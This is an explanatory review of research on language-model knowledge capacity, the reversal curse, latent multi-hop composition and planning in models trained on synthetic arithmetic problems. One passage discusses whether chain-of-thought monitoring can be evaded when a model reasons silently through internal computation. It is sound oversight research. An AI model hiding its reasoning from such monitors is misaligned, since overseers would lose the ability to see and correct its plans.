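With a million people, each name adds log₂(160,000,000 / 1,000,000) ≈ 7.3 bits. This brings the total to about 54.9 bits per person, or 54.9 million bits in all, which would fit in a model of 27.5 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's safer rule is 1.8 bits per parameter, since their models learned the data almost perfectly up to that load. By that rule, storing the data for a million people takes about 30.5 million parameters, roughly a quarter of GPT-2 small.

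### Training time, architecture and precision

The 2-bit figure assumes that each fact appears 1,000 times in training. Allen-Zhu and Li call each appearance an exposure, and one pass through a corpus can include many exposures to the same fact. They trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on datasets describing 10,000 to 10 million people. The best ratio of stored bits to parameters was always at least 2, and no model exceeded 2.3. The evidence is thinner for datasets of 2 million people or more, because they trained only one model size on each, chosen to be close to the expected limit.

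With 100 exposures, the best ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li take this as an estimate for rare facts, which would mean that storing a rare fact takes about twice as many parameters as storing a common one.

The bits-per-parameter ratio measures what a model has memorized, which may be more than it can use. When the wording of the biographies varied, fine-tuned models could answer questions about nearly everything they had stored, except at the limit of capacity, where the usable amount was lower by a factor of about 1.2. Models trained on one fixed biography per person also stored close to 2 bits per parameter, although models trained this way can answer almost no questions about those people after fine-tuning.

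After 1,000 exposures, architecture made almost no difference to how much a model stored. Llama and Mistral designs matched GPT-2, and so did a GPT-2 with no feed-forward layers, so attention layers can store facts too. After 100 exposures, Llama and Mistral stored less than GPT-2, by a factor of about 1.3. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two transformations of the input together. They found these layers slower and less stable to train. Allen-Zhu also used 100 exposures in Part 4.1, where he reports that Canon layers recover some of this loss and that linear models, a family of alternatives to the transformer, store about 40% more than transformers.

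The effect of gating on how many facts a model can hold is untested in real training. Allen-Zhu and Li cite an earlier finding that gating improves benchmark accuracy by about 1%. This doesn't contradict their result, because benchmark scores depend on other skills as well as stored facts.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks in each layer, called experts, and sends each token to only one or a few of them. With 32 experts, the laboratory model used 8.8% of its parameters on each token. Its capacity per parameter, counting all the experts, was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 times lower after 100. So the experts that one token doesn't use still hold facts that other tokens need.

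Allen-Zhu and Li tested lower precision by rounding the parameters of trained models from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit integers (int8). Capacity did not change, even in models already at the limit, so those models were using at least a quarter of the 8 bits available per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits cut capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter. They used only one rounding method, applied after training, and suggest that training with low precision in mind might do better.

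### Other estimates of capacity

A second widely cited estimate, from *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), puts the capacity of GPT-style models higher, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure comes from random tokens, though it is often cited alongside Allen-Zhu and Li as a measurement on real text. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits and no pattern to learn. Morris and colleagues trained models of about 100,000 to 20 million parameters on ever larger sets of these sequences until the number of memorized bits stopped rising.

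Part of the gap is probably due to the text. Every random token counts towards the total, whereas a model trained on biographies must also learn English sentences that don't count. Training time may also explain some of it. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, so a model of 7 million parameters would make more than 50,000 passes through a dataset just large enough to fill it, compared with 1,000 exposures in the biography experiments.

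Morris and colleagues also trained on real web text, but this gave no comparable figure because they measured "unintended memorization", which is the information a model has about its own training documents beyond what a reference model trained on much more text could predict. This quantity rose and then fell as the dataset grew, because the model began to learn general patterns instead of individual passages. The measure excludes the facts that Allen-Zhu and Li want to count, those that appear on thousands of web pages, such as the capital of the United States, because the reference model also knows them.

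*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures how many random sequences a LoRA adapter, the small correction described in the previous section, can store when added to a model pretrained on ordinary text. The highest capacity measured was 2.00 bits per parameter, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The match with Allen-Zhu and Li is probably a coincidence, because the paper reports its measurements as lower bounds that longer training might raise, and the sequences were again random tokens.

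The estimate of 2 bits per parameter is therefore untested for facts learned from real text. The evidence is better for the broader claim that capacity grows with the number of parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 factual questions ranging from famous facts to very obscure ones. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. This is compatible with storage that grows linearly with model size if larger models use their extra capacity for ever rarer facts. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, as expected if capacity per parameter is fixed.

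Among the mixture-of-experts models in Bojie Li's test, total parameters predicted the score better than the parameters active on each token, explaining 67% of the variation, compared with 41%. This agrees with the laboratory result.

This result calls for caution because larger models usually also train on more text. The test also left out any question that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which makes a tidy relationship with size more likely. The claims that capacity grows with model size, that idle experts are useful, and that rare facts need larger models are all partly confirmed, but nobody has tested whether rare facts take up twice as much capacity.

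Morris and colleagues found that halving precision from 32 to 16 bits lowered capacity only from 3.83 to 3.51 bits per parameter. This supports the idea that most of the digits in a parameter store no facts, but this experiment, too, used random tokens, so the int8 result remains untested for facts learned from real text.

### Junk text and source tags

Most web text contains few facts worth learning, so Allen-Zhu and Li diluted the useful biographies with junk. The useful ones made up one-eighth of the training tokens. In the main version, the junk was biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all, so a model could learn almost nothing lasting about them. Each person in the useful biographies still appeared at least 100 times.

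| Junk making up 7/8 of the tokens | Exposures per useful fact | Capacity for useful facts, compared with 100 exposures and no junk |
|---|---|---|
| Random people | 100 | up to 20 times lower |
| Random people | 300 | 3 times lower |
| Random people | 600 | 1.5 times lower |
| Random people | 1,000 | 1.3 times lower |
| The same 1,000 people over and over | 100 | unchanged |
| Random people, useful text marked with a special token | 100 | 2 times lower |
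| Random people, useful text marked with a special token | 300 | unchanged |

The model in the fourth row got 80 times as much training as the model without junk and still stored less. The same amount of repetitive junk did no harm, so the damage came from the junk's content rather than its volume.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) proposes that a model forgets a fact between encounters, and never learns it if the encounters are too far apart. Spacing alone can't explain the laboratory result, because repetitive junk pushed the encounters just as far apart as junk about random people and did no damage. Instead, each new random person seems to interfere with what the model has already stored, much as fine-tuning on new people erased facts about old ones in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments.

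No published experiment appears to have tested the junk effect directly in real pretraining. In Nvidia's runs, described in the previous section, better web text raised benchmark scores. But filtering replaces bad text with good text, so the model also sees more text containing useful facts, whereas the laboratory kept the exposures per useful fact constant. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, found that adding relevant pages to the training data improved factual scores, but this result has the same limitation. The size of the junk effect in the laboratory also depends on an unusually harsh kind of junk, since the useless biographies look exactly like the useful ones.

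The last two rows of the table show the remedy. Allen-Zhu and Li put the same special token at the start of every useful biography, without any explanation of what the token meant, and the model learned the marked text much better. They compare this to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph, and expect a model to detect on its own which websites are worth learning from.

Several groups have since tried this on web text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with each document's web address in front of it needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that the method reduces the number of training tokens needed by 30 to 40% across such studies, even on text that developers have already filtered. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) got equally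 good results after scrambling each address into a meaningless code, so it was enough to mark which documents belong together, as in the laboratory.

It is less certain that tags help because models use them to find high-quality text. If that were the reason, a quality score in front of each document should work at least as well, but *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found that quality scores and topic labels did not speed up training. *Metadata Conditioning* cites this explanation, from Allen-Zhu and Li, as one of two hypotheses and does not settle the mechanism. Tags may also help less with factual recall. In experiments with invented grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that tags helped on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones, and people usually ask for facts in short questions.

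Studies of real pretraining therefore partly confirm the benefit of source tags. The tags make training more efficient, but these studies measured general benchmark scores rather than the number of facts a model stores, so it's unclear whether the gain comes from the mechanism Allen-Zhu and Li proposed.

### The extrapolation to Wikipedia

The prediction about Wikipedia assumes that 7 billion parameters hold 2 bits each, or 14 billion bits in total. English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024. For textbooks, Allen-Zhu and Li used publishers' catalogues to estimate at most 100,000 distinct books of 160,000 words each, or 16 billion words. They say they "believe" the combined 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

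That belief implies a density of about 0.7 bits per word, for which they give no measurement. Their own example biography has 54 words and 47.6 bits, or about 0.9 bits per word. At that density, the same books and articles would contain about 18 billion bits, more than the model can hold. The true density may well be lower, because real prose repeats itself and facts are partly predictable from one another, but the conclusion depends on that density, which nobody has measured.

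The prediction also assumes that the model meets every fact about 1,000 times in varied wording, without harmful junk, and that it can use nearly all its parameters for facts. A general-purpose model also needs parameters for grammar, code and reasoning. The largest model in the main experiments had about half a billion parameters, so the prediction extrapolates the law to a model 14 times as large.

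Bojie Li cites a far less optimistic estimate by Lu and co-authors. They estimated that memorizing all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Wikidata and Wikipedia don't contain the same facts, so this doesn't refute the prediction, but it shows how much such estimates depend on what counts as a fact. The abstract of the 2025 conference version by Allen-Zhu and Li leaves out the prediction, although their slides for the same conference still include it. The prediction is untested, because nobody has trained a 7-billion-parameter model under the conditions it assumes.

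## Why models recall facts they cannot compare, invert or chain

A model that can recite a fact may still be unable to do anything else with it. In Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested knowledge manipulation, which means comparing, classifying, inverting or combining stored facts. Their models did badly at very simple operations on facts they had stored almost perfectly, and they almost never managed to identify a person from that person's attributes. Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that these weaknesses are inherent to language models is too strong for some of the operations, as their own data and several later experiments show.

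### Four operations on stored facts

The experiments start from the GPT-2 model trained on five shuffled wordings of each of the 100,000 invented biographies. It could be trained to give nearly everyone's birth date and 98% of majors, so poor recall could not explain a later failure. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned it on a new kind of question about up to half of the people and tested it on the other half, as in Part 3.1.

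Even retrieval, the simplest operation, failed when the model had to start in the middle of a stored string. A model that can give Anya Briar Forger's full birth date, October 2, 1996, may fail to give the year alone, apparently because it must write the month and day first. If every biography names the employer before the work city, the model answers "Which company and where?" almost perfectly but does badly when it must give the city first.

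Allen-Zhu and Li used birth months and majors for the classification and comparison tasks. Majors have no natural order, so they gave each of the 100 majors a "luckiness" score from 0 (Computer Science) to 99 (Music). One set of models trained only on direct answers. For another set, half of the training questions came with a minimal chain of thought, which wrote out the relevant attributes before the answer. For example, if Anya majored in Communications (28) and Sabrina in Music (99), a model in the second set learns to answer how much luckier Anya's major is than Sabrina's with "Communications; Music. -71". All models in the table trained on questions about 50,000 people.

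| Question about people in the test half | Guessing | Trained on direct answers, answers directly | Trained on both kinds, answers directly | Trained on both kinds, writes attributes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was she born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Was she born in a later month than he was? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| What is her major's score modulo 5? | 20.0% | 31.6% | 34.2% | 99.3% |
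| Is her major luckier than his? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier is it? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |
| What is her major's score? | 1.0% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 99.0% |

The difficulty almost disappears when the model writes the attribute before answering, but training on such examples does little to help a model that must answer directly. The remaining errors come mostly from recall. With 10,000 people in training, the model wrote the correct birth month 91.0% of the time. If it then applied the even-or-odd rule perfectly and guessed otherwise, it would score 91.0 + 9.0 × 0.5 = 95.5%, close to its actual score of 94.2%.

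The last row is odd because the model learned a new label for each of the 100 majors but could hardly sort the same majors into five groups. Allen-Zhu and Li regard the relabelling as rephrasing a fact rather than manipulating it, but this does not explain the difference.

The paper's claim that the weakness is inherent fits only some of these tasks. The even-month question has just 12 cases to learn, yet the model needed questions about 10,000 people to reach 76% accuracy. With 50,000 people, it reached 95%. In a larger experiment, with a model 5.5 times the size of GPT-2 small and questions about 2.5 million people, direct answers about which major is luckier were right about 70% of the time, which is more than the "barely better than chance" described in the paper's text. Only the subtraction of scores stayed at 1%. Learning to compare stored facts in a single step seems extremely inefficient,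 but not always impossible.

Inverse search means finding a person from their attributes. The easiest of the ten versions gave the model all six attributes and asked only for a first name, of which there were 400. Accuracy was still near zero for every architecture, model size and way of varying the biographies. Mixing questions into pretraining, which had made ordinary recall work in Part 3.1, did not help. Accuracy rose only when the pretraining text placed some attributes before the person's name, which meant the model no longer had to invert anything.

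### Why storing "A is B" does not provide "B is A"

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, independently found the same failure in models pretrained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on statements about fictitious celebrities, using 30 paraphrases of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"), the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time. When they put the name first, it never could, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Adding other facts stated in both orders, so that the model could learn that facts can be reversed, made no difference.

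The loss function explains most of this. For a sentence with a name A followed by a description B, the loss is

−log p(A) − log p(B | A).

The reverse question needs p(A | B), the probability of the name given the description, and no term in the loss trains it. In principle the model could work it out with Bayes' rule:

p(A | B) = p(B | A) p(A) / Σ p(B | A′) p(A′).

But the sum covers every name A′ that the model has stored, 100,000 of them in the biography experiments. A network that looks up descriptions by name would have to try all the names to find the one that fits, and nothing in its training teaches it to do that in one pass. Berglund and colleagues suggest a similar explanation based on the training updates. Training on "A is B" adds information about B to the model's representation of A, but nothing makes it add information about A to the representation of B.

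Well-varied biographies don't solve the problem, because they tie each attribute more closely to the person's name, so the model can still retrieve the attribute only from the name.

Reversing a fact means inverting its relation as well as swapping two phrases. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the task as going from A R B to B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" becomes "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise". Controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) traced reversal failures to word order rather than to a failure to understand that "mother" turns into "son". When the training data presented facts in both orders, forward and reverse accuracy became nearly identical. The models of Berglund and colleagues also reversed facts without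 trouble when the prompt contained them, which suggests that they understood the inverse relation.

Two other remedies change the training instead of the facts. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but with names and other chosen phrases kept intact. "Anya Briar Forger worked for Meta Platforms" would become "Meta Platforms for worked Anya Briar Forger", so the model is also trained to predict the name from the employer. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models trained normally with the same amount of computation. The other remedy drops strict left-to-right prediction. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in blanked-out passages,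 against 0% for Llama. This complicates Allen-Zhu and Li's argument that a model that reads in both directions cannot help, which they based on BERT, a model that fills in single masked words and struggles even with forward recall.

Berglund and colleagues confirmed the laboratory finding for left-to-right models. They varied only the order of the statements, in models pretrained on real text, and the result was as stark as in the laboratory. They tested facts added by fine-tuning, but they cite a separate analysis of pretraining data with a similar result. In that analysis, training examples influenced a model's answer far more when they stated the fact in the matching order.

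### Grokking and the two-hop circuit

Many models that know both facts needed for a two-hop question still fail to chain them unless they write out the first one. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch to find out whether it could learn to chain facts without writing out the first, and where in the network it would do so.

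Their data contained 2,000 invented entities, each linked to 20 others by relations such as "wife" or "birthplace", for a total of 40,000 "atomic" facts. The training set contained all of these, plus a sample of composed facts that join two atomic ones, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". They built the training set's composed facts from only 95% of the atomic facts and used the other 5% to test whether the model could apply the composition rule to any fact it had stored.

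The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. At that point it got at most 9.2% of new combinations right, even when it had seen the facts in other combinations. Wang and colleagues kept training, and accuracy rose to almost 100% after about 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

Wang and colleagues used two tools to see what had changed. The logit lens shows which token a hidden state from the middle of the network would produce if it were the final state. Causal tracing replaces one hidden state with the corresponding state from a run on a different input and records whether the prediction changes. For an input of three tokens standing for "Barack", "wife" and "birth year", the grokked model works as follows.

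1. In layers 1 to 5, it retrieves the first fact. The hidden state at "wife" now encodes Michelle, the "bridge" between the two facts.
2. The hidden state at "birth year" still encodes only the relation itself, because the model has no use for it until it has the bridge.
3. In layers 5 to 8, it combines the two states, retrieves Michelle's birth year and outputs 1964.

Before grokking, the state at "wife" already encoded Michelle, but changing it hardly affected the answer. The model had most likely memorized "Barack, wife, birth year → 1964" as a separate fact. Memorizing is quick to learn but takes more storage. With 7.2 composed facts for every atomic one, a model that memorizes everything must store 8.2 facts per atomic fact, while a model that uses the circuit stores at most 2, one copy in the lower layers and one in the upper layers. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters,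 favours the solution that stores less in the long run. Consistent with this, a stronger penalty and a higher ratio of composed to atomic facts each sped up grokking. At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data.

The second copy also explains why, after 2 million steps, the model still could not combine the 5% of facts that training had never combined with others. The state at "wife" encoded the right person for these facts too. But the upper layers store only facts that served as a second step during training, so they had no birth year to retrieve.

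Comparison avoids this problem because the model needs only one copy of each fact. To decide which of two people is older, it looks up both ages at the same time in the lower layers, then compares them in the upper layers. The grokked model could compare entities that had not appeared in any training comparison. Allen-Zhu and Li's models could barely compare majors, but they were trained very differently. Wang and colleagues mixed comparisons with facts from the start, at 7.2 comparisons per fact, and trained far past overfitting, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li added comparisons in a short fine-tuning run on an already trained model. A model can therefore learn to compare facts in a single pass, but ordinary fine-tuning is a poor way to teach it.

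Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) returned to the biographies to test composition in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They gave each of 100,000 people a friend and an enemy and asked questions such as "When was Y's closest friend born?" Their GPT-2 model was 97% accurate on single facts but about 1% accurate on these questions. They then tried nine ways of adding composed statements about some of the people to pretraining. The best raised accuracy to 76% on questions about other people in this exposed group. For people who had appeared only in plain biographies, accuracy stayed at 1 to 2% with all nine methods. Statements that named the friend were useless on their own, while statements that left the friend out, as the test questions do, worked much better. A model six times the size did no better on the unexposed people.

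A possible fix is to let the upper layers use the facts stored in the lower ones. Wang and colleagues found that sharing parameters between layers improved composition for facts that training had not combined. But *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) notes that an earlier success of this kind relied on 12.6 composed facts per atomic fact. With two or four, its own looped model, which applies the same layers repeatedly, did not generalize to such facts. Web text probably contains fewer composed statements than that for most obscure people, so the fix may not work in real training.

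### Composition in models trained on ordinary text

Results from large pretrained models are less clear-cut. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and tested whether they could chain two of these without writing out any reasoning. The models failed, as synthetic-task experiments would predict, but they could chain an invented fact with one they already knew. The circuit may explain this. A well-known fact has probably served as a second step many times in pretraining, so the upper layers hold a copy of it, while an invented fact is stored only where fine-tuning put it.

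*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) adds a more specific explanation, based on experiments with Qwen2.5 models. After ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, the 7-billion-parameter model composed them 30% of the time and the 14-billion-parameter model 38%, compared with 61% for facts the larger model already knew. The paper's method trains the hidden state for the bridge entity to resemble the state the base model has when it reads that entity's name, which raised the larger model's score to 78%. Training the state to resemble the vector that makes the model output the name gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning. In Wang and colleagues' terms, fine-tuning can teach a model to say "Michelle" without producing the internal state that the second lookup needs as its input.

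This result weakens the claim by Karmim and colleagues that exposure to composed statements is necessary for silent composition. They tested only changes to the training text, in models of under a billion parameters. A training signal applied directly to hidden states can apparently substitute in part for that exposure, at least when the base model already knows the bridge entity.

*ImplicitHop* (2026) tested how well current Kimi, DeepSeek and Nemotron models combine facts from Wikidata without writing out the steps. All of them combined two facts perfectly when the prompt supplied the facts, but only 37 to 64% of the time from memory. No model exceeded 12% from memory on chains of four or more. Even the two-step scores may be too high, because models can sometimes answer without combining the facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning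 without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen her name and "United States" together so often that it needs neither fact. They therefore exclude questions whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in training.

The laboratory finding that models fail to chain facts they have stored separately is partly confirmed. Large models also fail this way, but far from always, and the failure is worst for newly taught facts. The claim about the circuit is also partly confirmed. Studies of pretrained models find that the second step is the weaker one, and one study finds that this step relies on late feed-forward layers, where the small model keeps its second copy of the facts. Grokking is untested for factual recall in real pretraining. Developers don't usually train for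 dozens of times longer than it takes to fit their data, and a large corpus may not allow training that long.

### Has the weakness shrunk?

The first evidence on large models is now mostly of historical interest. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten attempts at each question. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity in only 33% of those cases. Allen-Zhu and Li asked GPT-4 for neighbouring sentences in *Pride and Prejudice*. It gave the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8%. When asked to compare the birth dates of people born between 1900 and 1910, it was right 52.3% of the time, no better than guessing, although it could state nearly all the dates.

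Reverse recall has improved a great deal since 2023. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the direct order and 74% in reverse. Nearly all of the 13 models tested did worse in reverse. The questions differ from those of 2023, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a nine-point gap is far from total failure.

Larger models alone probably didn't cause this. GPT-3's reverse accuracy stayed at about zero from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. A better explanation is that larger and more varied corpora state more facts in both directions, so models don't need to invert them. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the curse persists even with trillions of tokens because of Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few things are mentioned very often and most things rarely. An obscure fact may therefore appear in only one order. Developers may also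 have added reversed text, but OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't tell.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* interprets the remaining gap between direct and reverse questions as a problem of recall, not of missing knowledge. In a multiple-choice format, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. The paper takes this as a sign that models store the association in both directions, though that may not follow.

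A multiple-choice question shows the model the candidate answers, so it can check them in the forward direction. Given "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" and Tom Cruise as an option, it only has to recall who Tom Cruise's mother is. A model that stored the fact only in that direction would still be able to answer correctly.

There is less evidence for classification and comparison. In the abstract of the 2025 conference version, Allen-Zhu and Li extend their conclusion to GPT-4o, but they could not control that model's training data, so they show only that it behaves similarly. By the standard used here, the claim that fine-tuning cannot efficiently teach single-step comparison is untested at scale.

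### Does written reasoning make the limit unimportant?

Writing out the reasoning largely solves the problem in everyday use. A model that first writes "October" correctly judges whether the month's number is even, and most current assistants can reason in writing before they answer. Chaining facts is also much easier when the model can write down the fact that links them. Inverse search is the exception, because the missing item is the name that the model would have to write first. Sometimes the model can work around this. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing out the verse number, subtracting one and reciting the verse with that number, which works because verse numbers appear on the web both before and after the verses. Otherwise, the practical solution is to let the model search a database or the web.

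The post presenting *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* argues that this limit matters for overseeing a model by reading its chain of thought. Such monitoring fails if the model can reason equally well through internal computation that nobody can read. On this view, failure at silent two-hop recall is good news, since a model that can't combine two remembered facts in a single pass would struggle to carry out a longer plan without writing down some of its reasoning.

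The evidence gives this hope only limited support. Current open models already join two remembered facts about half the time, so an overseer can't assume that a two-step inference will be written out. Models rarely chain four or more facts from memory in one pass, which is more reassuring, but they may be better at other kinds of reasoning. Training can also change this limit. The method that raised composition from 38% to 78% needed neither a larger model nor a new architecture, and a developer could adopt something like it simply to make new facts more useful. A safety argument that relies on what a model can't do silently would then need new measurements after each such change in training.

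## How models learn multi-step reasoning from generated arithmetic problems

The limits on silent reasoning described so far concern facts that a model has stored. When the facts are in the prompt, even a small transformer can do a great deal of reasoning before it writes anything. In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu, Li, Tian Ye and Zicheng Xu trained GPT-2 models from scratch on generated word problems. Before writing the first step of a solution, the models had already worked out which quantities they would need. In Part 2.2, the researchers studied how a model learns to correct its own mistakes on such problems, and concluded that corrections have to be in the pretraining text because light fine-tuning afterwards can't add the skill. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with reasoning models that learned to backtrack after pretraining.

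### The problem generator

The problems imitate GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, but leave out its common-sense knowledge and most of its arithmetic. A program builds each problem in three steps.

1. It picks a few items from a fixed hierarchy, for example schools that contain classrooms that contain backpacks, and decides which items contain which. Each link becomes a quantity, such as the number of messenger backpacks in each film studio.
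2. It draws a dependency graph, in which each of these quantities is computed from up to four others, one of which may be a random number. The graph has no loops, so some order of computation always works.
3. It writes one sentence for each quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question about a single quantity.

The program does not state totals, such as the number of backpacks of all kinds in a film studio. The model has to learn from many problems which items are backpacks, then add up their counts. After each problem, the training text gives a solution that computes only the quantities the question requires, in an order that lets each step use earlier results.

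Difficulty is the number of operations in the solution, and setting a quantity to a given number counts as one. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 is kept, so numbers never grow large. A problem with three operations, in the generator's style but with better grammar, looks like this:

> Each film studio has 12 more school daypacks than messenger backpacks. Riverview High has 5 times as many film studios as each film studio has messenger backpacks. Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks. How many backpacks does each film studio have?

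The solution takes three steps:

1. Messenger backpacks: W = 13.
2. School daypacks: g = 12 + W = 25, which becomes 2.
3. All backpacks: c = W + g = 13 + 2 = 15.

After the first step, the model could also compute the number of film studios at Riverview High (5 × 13 = 65, which becomes 19). The answer doesn't depend on that number, so the training solution would leave it out.

The model could not realistically memorize the solutions. It has about 100 million parameters, while there are at least 7 billion kinds of solution with 15 operations and 90 trillion with 21, even ignoring numbers, names and sentence order. The researchers also tested it only on kinds of solution excluded from the training data.

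### Problems longer than any in training

One set of models trained on problems with up to 15 operations and another on problems with up to 21. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right. The 12-layer model solved about 99% of new problems at the longest training length. On problems longer than any in training, the first set solved 92% of those with 20 operations and 78% with 23, while the second set solved 96% with 28 operations and 84% with 32. The researchers report that in 2024 GPT-4, given worked examples in its prompt, could not solve such problems beyond 10 operations.

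Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticizes the research in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024). He points out that the longer problems differ from the training problems only in how many sentences they have. He also calls the problems gibberish. Every sentence follows one template, and the arithmetic is modulo 23, so seven children with 20 cookies each would have two cookies in total. He calculates that 7 billion kinds of 15-step solution amount to only about four choices per step.

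Davis is right that we can infer little from these results about how well language models solve ordinary word problems, which describe everyday situations and require the reader to decide which numbers matter. But the generator was meant to isolate one part of the task, deciding what to compute and in what order, and the models learned it well enough to solve problems 50% longer than any they were trained on. No one has tested whether the same holds for models trained on web text, because no one can be sure how long the longest problem in a web corpus is.

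### What the model has worked out before it writes

On ordinary test problems, the models also wrote solutions close to the shortest possible, computing almost no unnecessary quantities, even at lengths they had never seen. To find out how, Allen-Zhu, Li and their co-authors cut the text off at some point, appended the name of a quantity, and trained a nearly linear probe on the last hidden state to answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the solution need this quantity?" As a control, they ran the same probe on a randomly initialized transformer.

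After the model had read the problem and the question, but before it had written any of the solution, the probe predicted whether a given quantity would be needed. Its accuracy was 99.6% for problems with 21 operations and 95.5% for problems with 32. During the solution, other probes could identify which quantities the model had already computed, their values, and which quantities it could compute next. In the backpack example, the first probe should classify school daypacks as needed and Riverview High's film studios as not needed. After the first step, the probe for what can be computed next should classify both as computable.

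Davis accepts that the models write the shortest solutions, but thinks the planning result follows from this and adds nothing. It doesn't quite follow, because a model could write only necessary steps by computing, one step at a time, whether the next quantity is necessary. The probe shows that the list of necessary quantities is nearly complete from the start.

The probe's errors also often match the models' mistakes. The researchers made unusual problems by changing the question after generating each problem, and on these the models sometimes computed quantities they didn't need. In half to four-fifths of those cases, depending on the length of the problem and whether the question came first or last, the probe had also marked the unneeded quantity as needed. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the models use the information the probe finds.

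After reading a problem but before seeing its question, the study's models already encoded which quantities depended on which others, including those the solution would never use. The probe was right about 99% of the time on dependent pairs, so it wasn't simply exploiting the fact that most pairs are independent. The researchers call this a skill beyond what the training data required, and perhaps an early sign of general intelligence. Davis replies that the model is trained to predict the next token, not to solve the problem, and that encoding the dependencies probably helps with prediction. His explanation is more convincing, because when the question comes last it could be about any quantity, and a model that has all the dependencies ready will predict the solution better on average.

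There is good evidence that large models plan ahead, though the evidence is of a different kind. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model activated internal features for candidate rhyme words such as "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that feature or injected another word, the model wrote a different line that led to the new ending. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained probes on several open models' representations of a prompt. The probes could predict properties of the coming answer, such as its length and number of reasoning steps.

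The rhyme experiment tests the effect of changing the model's internal state, which gives stronger evidence than any probe. But it shows planning for only one word, and predicting the number of steps in a solution doesn't show that a model has planned what each step will be. The evidence therefore partly confirms that models plan their solutions before writing them. No one has tested whether large models also work out dependencies they haven't been asked about.

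### Depth and the length of reasoning

The researchers trained models with different numbers of layers to see what a network needs to plan. The narrower models in this table have similar parameter counts, and the 4-layer model has about twice as many.

| Layers | Width of hidden state | Accuracy at 21 operations (longest in training) | Accuracy at 32 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,920 | 71.7% | 27.3% |
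| 8 | 960 | 99.1% | 82.2% |
| 12 | 768 | 99.5% | 84.3% |
| 16 | 640 | 99.6% | 88.5% |
| 20 | 576 | 99.8% | 87.4% |

The 4-layer model does far worse than a 20-layer model half its size. Most of the gain from adding layers comes between 4 and 8 layers, with none between 16 and 20. These scores are for problems with the question at the end. When the question came first, the 4-layer model scored 53.2% at 32 operations, compared with 27.3% when it came last, perhaps because the model could start planning as it read.

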